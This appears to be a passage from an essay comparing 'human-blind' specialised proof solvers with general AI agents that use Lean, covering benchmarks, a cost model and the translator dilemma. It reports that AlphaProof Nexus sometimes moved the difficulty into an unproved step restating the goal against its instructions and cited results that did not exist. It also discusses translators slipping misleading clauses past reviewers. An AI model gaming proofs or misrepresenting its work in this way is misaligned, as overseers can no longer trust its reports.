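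In Hubinger's terms, the track had lost its training competitiveness. Two years of specialised research are a poor investment if general models will have the same skills before it is finished. The decision is weaker evidence about human-blindness, since the organisation would have adapted the most advanced AI available and had no instruction to withhold information about people from it.

ARIA kept developing languages and software for mathematical assurance, but broadened the work so that general models could use these tools too. Dalrymple's main example of an application was a formally verified firewall to protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control. He expected AI companies to train their models on such tasks, because a proof has to cover every case, so it is harder to fake than a program that only has to pass some tests. On its funding page, ARIA now invites teams to build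 security software with machine-checked proofs, "using AI as a central means", and a separate team will attack each system to test it.

### General models that use proof checkers

The two designs are merging in Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, which Tsoukalas and colleagues used on the integer-sequence conjectures. In the basic version, a general model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, writes Lean, reads the compiler's error messages and tries again. The full version can also pass parts of a problem to AlphaProof, and it keeps a pool of partial proofs and develops the most promising ones.

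The full version solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each. Tsoukalas and colleagues then gave those nine to the basic version, which solved them all, though it cost more on the hardest. They see "an ongoing shift from specialized trained systems toward simple agentic loops". Since they didn't run the basic version on the other 344 problems, the test shows that a general model could solve these nine without the specialist, but not which version would solve more overall.

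A larger comparison favours the general models. *OEIS Open* gave the 492 integer-sequence conjectures to general models equipped with little more than Lean, some mathematical software and a text editor. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30% of them, GPT-5.5 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%, whereas AlphaProof Nexus had resolved 9% at a similar cost of about $10 per success. But Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were two to three months newer than the Gemini model inside Nexus, which may explain part of the gap. This is also a practical handicap for specialised systems, because if building one around a general model takes several months, rivals will have a newer model by the time it is ready.

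*Formal Conjectures* reports how specialised and general systems did on the same 100 Lean statements, most of which were theorems that people had already proved or simple checks on definitions.

| System | How it worked | Proved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General model, single reply without tools | 22.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | General model, single reply without tools | 38.6 |
| AlphaProof | Specialised solver | 48.7 |
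| AlphaProof Nexus | Gemini 3.1 Pro with Lean and AlphaProof | 66.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | General model with Lean tools | 68.0 |

AlphaProof did better than any general model working without tools, though it has only 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), which is very small for a modern AI model. It also appears to have helped Gemini a great deal, although some of the improvement must have come from the compiler's feedback. But a newer general model with access to Lean did slightly better than Gemini and AlphaProof together. General models may also have read proofs of some of these theorems in training, which would inflate their results compared with those of a solver that worked the proofs out.

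Several provers built around a general model now do the translation too. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that AxiomProver solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, a very hard contest for American university students, with proofs in Lean, and finished eight within the exam's time. According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), researchers give AxiomProver a problem in ordinary language, and it writes both the Lean statement and the proof. Numina-Lean-Agent also solved all 12, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), and *Turing Agent* (2026) describes it as a general coding agent with Lean tools. Aarhus University, where one of the Nexus researchers works, notes that the strongest mathematical systems, both formal and informal, typically run on general models.

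The proof checker is worth keeping in these systems. Tsoukalas and colleagues found two common faults in Nexus's attempts at the problems it failed to solve. The AI often moved the whole difficulty into a single unproved step that restated the goal, even when its instructions forbade this. It also relied on "established results" that did not exist. A reader might miss either fault in an English proof, but Lean does not accept a proof with a missing step.

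General agents also benefit from the work people put into formal statements. OpenAI's AI proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time under a suitable outside force. For the Lean version, OpenAI took the existing statement from the *Formal Conjectures* collection and changed only technical details such as notation. Reusable statements reduce the work of translation for every competitor, so they give a split system no particular advantage.

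The split survives mostly in the interface. A user of Nexus supplies a Lean file, an expert confirms that the formal statement matches the intended problem, and the kernel checks the proof. But the model that writes the proof has learned from an enormous amount of human text, and the user can add notes in plain English. The user gets a trustworthy proof, but not the protection that Kumar and Garrabrant hoped a solver with no knowledge of people would provide.

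### When a checked answer is worth more

A split system that answers fewer requests than a general agent can still be the better choice if its answers are more reliable. Suppose 100 people each have a task worth $100 to them, and the two systems perform as follows.

| System | Right | Wrong, and nobody notices | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split system with checked answers | 60 | 1 | 39 |
| General agent without a checker | 80 | 10 | 10 |

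The split system's one wrong answer is a correct proof of a mistranslated statement. If each unnoticed mistake costs c dollars, the totals are

split system = 6,000 − c

general agent = 8,000 − 10c

The general agent and the split system are worth the same when a mistake costs about $222. If a mistake costs $50, the general agent is worth $7,500 and the split system $5,950. If it costs $1,000, the split system is worth $5,000 and the general agent loses $2,000. In general, the break-even cost is the total value of the general agent's extra right answers divided by the number of its extra wrong answers.

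A user can also pay a reviewer to check the general agent's answers. If the reviewer charges $5 per answer and catches eight of the ten mistakes, the general agent is worth 7,550 − 2c. The split system also needs someone to compare its statements with the requests. At $5 for each of 61 statements, the split system is worth 5,695 − c, and the break-even cost of a mistake rises to $1,855. But a long argument usually takes more effort to check than a short statement. If checking the general agent's work costs $50 per answer, its total falls to 3,500 − 2c, which is less than the split system's total no matter how much a mistake costs. The user would then rely on the general agent unchecked when a mistake costs less than about $256, and choose the split system otherwise.

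Published AI error rates on research mathematics vary widely. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, reports that the best model got six or seven of ten research-level problems right. If it presented its wrong answers as confidently as its right ones, and a right answer were worth $100, using it would be worthwhile only when a mistake cost less than about $150 to $233. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites an earlier Google DeepMind project on Erdős problems, in which reviewers found only 6.5% of the 200 AI solutions they graded "meaningfully correct". With 13 useful answers and 187 useless ones, the break-even cost of a mistake falls to about $7, which is less than a few minutes of an expert's time would cost.

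General agents have improved since those tests, and each improvement shrinks the market for checked answers. If the agent in the example rose to 88 right answers and 2 unnoticed mistakes, the break-even cost of a mistake, without reviewers, would be $2,800. The split system would keep customers for whom one mistake can cost far more than that, such as chip makers and power grid operators, but would lose most of the others.

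A general agent that uses Lean is a more serious competitor. Suppose it returns 65 right answers and one wrong one, all with checked proofs. It is then worth 6,500 − c dollars, which is $500 more than the split system no matter how much a mistake costs. The extra value of a checked answer comes from the checker, and a general agent can use the same one. To compete, a split system needs a stronger or cheaper solver, or customers who value human-blindness itself at $5 or more per request in this example. Many customers may not, because much of the benefit of a safer solver goes to other people.

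### Whether a good translator is already a general agent

A developer can try to close the gap by improving the translator, but a translator has to understand people's wishes well to state them well. The best translator is therefore likely to be a general agent with a detailed model of human beings, which is what the design was supposed to avoid. A translator that capable may also be able to solve the problems itself, which would make the human-blind solver unnecessary.

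Recent results support the first part of this. Zhang and colleagues found that the newest general models translate far better than specialised ones, and Wang and colleagues found that larger general models translate better than smaller ones. So far, the best way to improve the translator has been to use a better general model.

The usual reply is that the translator doesn't need the solver's skill. Loeffler and Stoll, for example, stated the Riemann hypothesis in Lean without being able to prove it. AI translators can also be much better at stating results than at proving them. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote acceptable drafts of most statements in Wang and colleagues' benchmark but proved only about a quarter of the final versions. Reviewers also found no mistranslations among the integer-sequence conjectures that Nexus proved. The conditions were favourable, since Sol could read the original papers and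 the conjectures mostly involve whole numbers and simple operations. Still, these results show that a translator can be useful to a solver that is much better at mathematics.

But this reply is about mathematical skill, and Kumar and Garrabrant were worried about knowledge of people. A translator that can't prove hard theorems might still be very good at persuading its users. Whether it needs to know about people depends on the task. To state a theorem or the property "never crashes with a memory error", a translator has to know the subject and the formal language but hardly anything about what people want. A human expert can also write these statements. To plan a bus network, a translator has to know what passengers would mind, including things they would not think to mention. The dilemma is therefore weak when a task needs little translation, and it gets stronger as the task needs more.

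Even with a general agent as the translator, the split gives some protection, because the translator can influence the solver only through the formal statement, which people can read before the solver starts. This check works well for a theorem of a few lines but less well for a specification with hundreds of clauses, where people could easily overlook a misleading one. It also doesn't stop the translator from misleading people in conversation.

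The other part of the dilemma, that a good translator would make the solver unnecessary, depends on how much better the solver is than a general agent at solving the problem. In optimisation it is far better. A language model can formulate a planning problem well, but it still passes it to a conventional solver, because such solvers are good at searching through millions of variables. These human-blind solvers are still used alongside general agents.

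AlphaProof, a specialist theorem prover, was ahead of the general models of 2024 on formal proofs, but by 2026 Claude Opus 5 with Lean tools was well ahead of it on the *Formal Conjectures* test set. Because AlphaProof is so small, the comparison doesn't show how much of that gap is due to specialisation. AlphaProof also isn't human-blind, since it started from a pre-trained language model and practised on problems that people had written. To find out how much human-blindness hurts performance, someone would have to train a prover on formal material alone, with as much computing power as the leading general models receive. That would be hard to justify commercially, because the developer would have to recover the cost of training from formal problems alone, whereas the developer of a general model can recover it from every use people find for the model.
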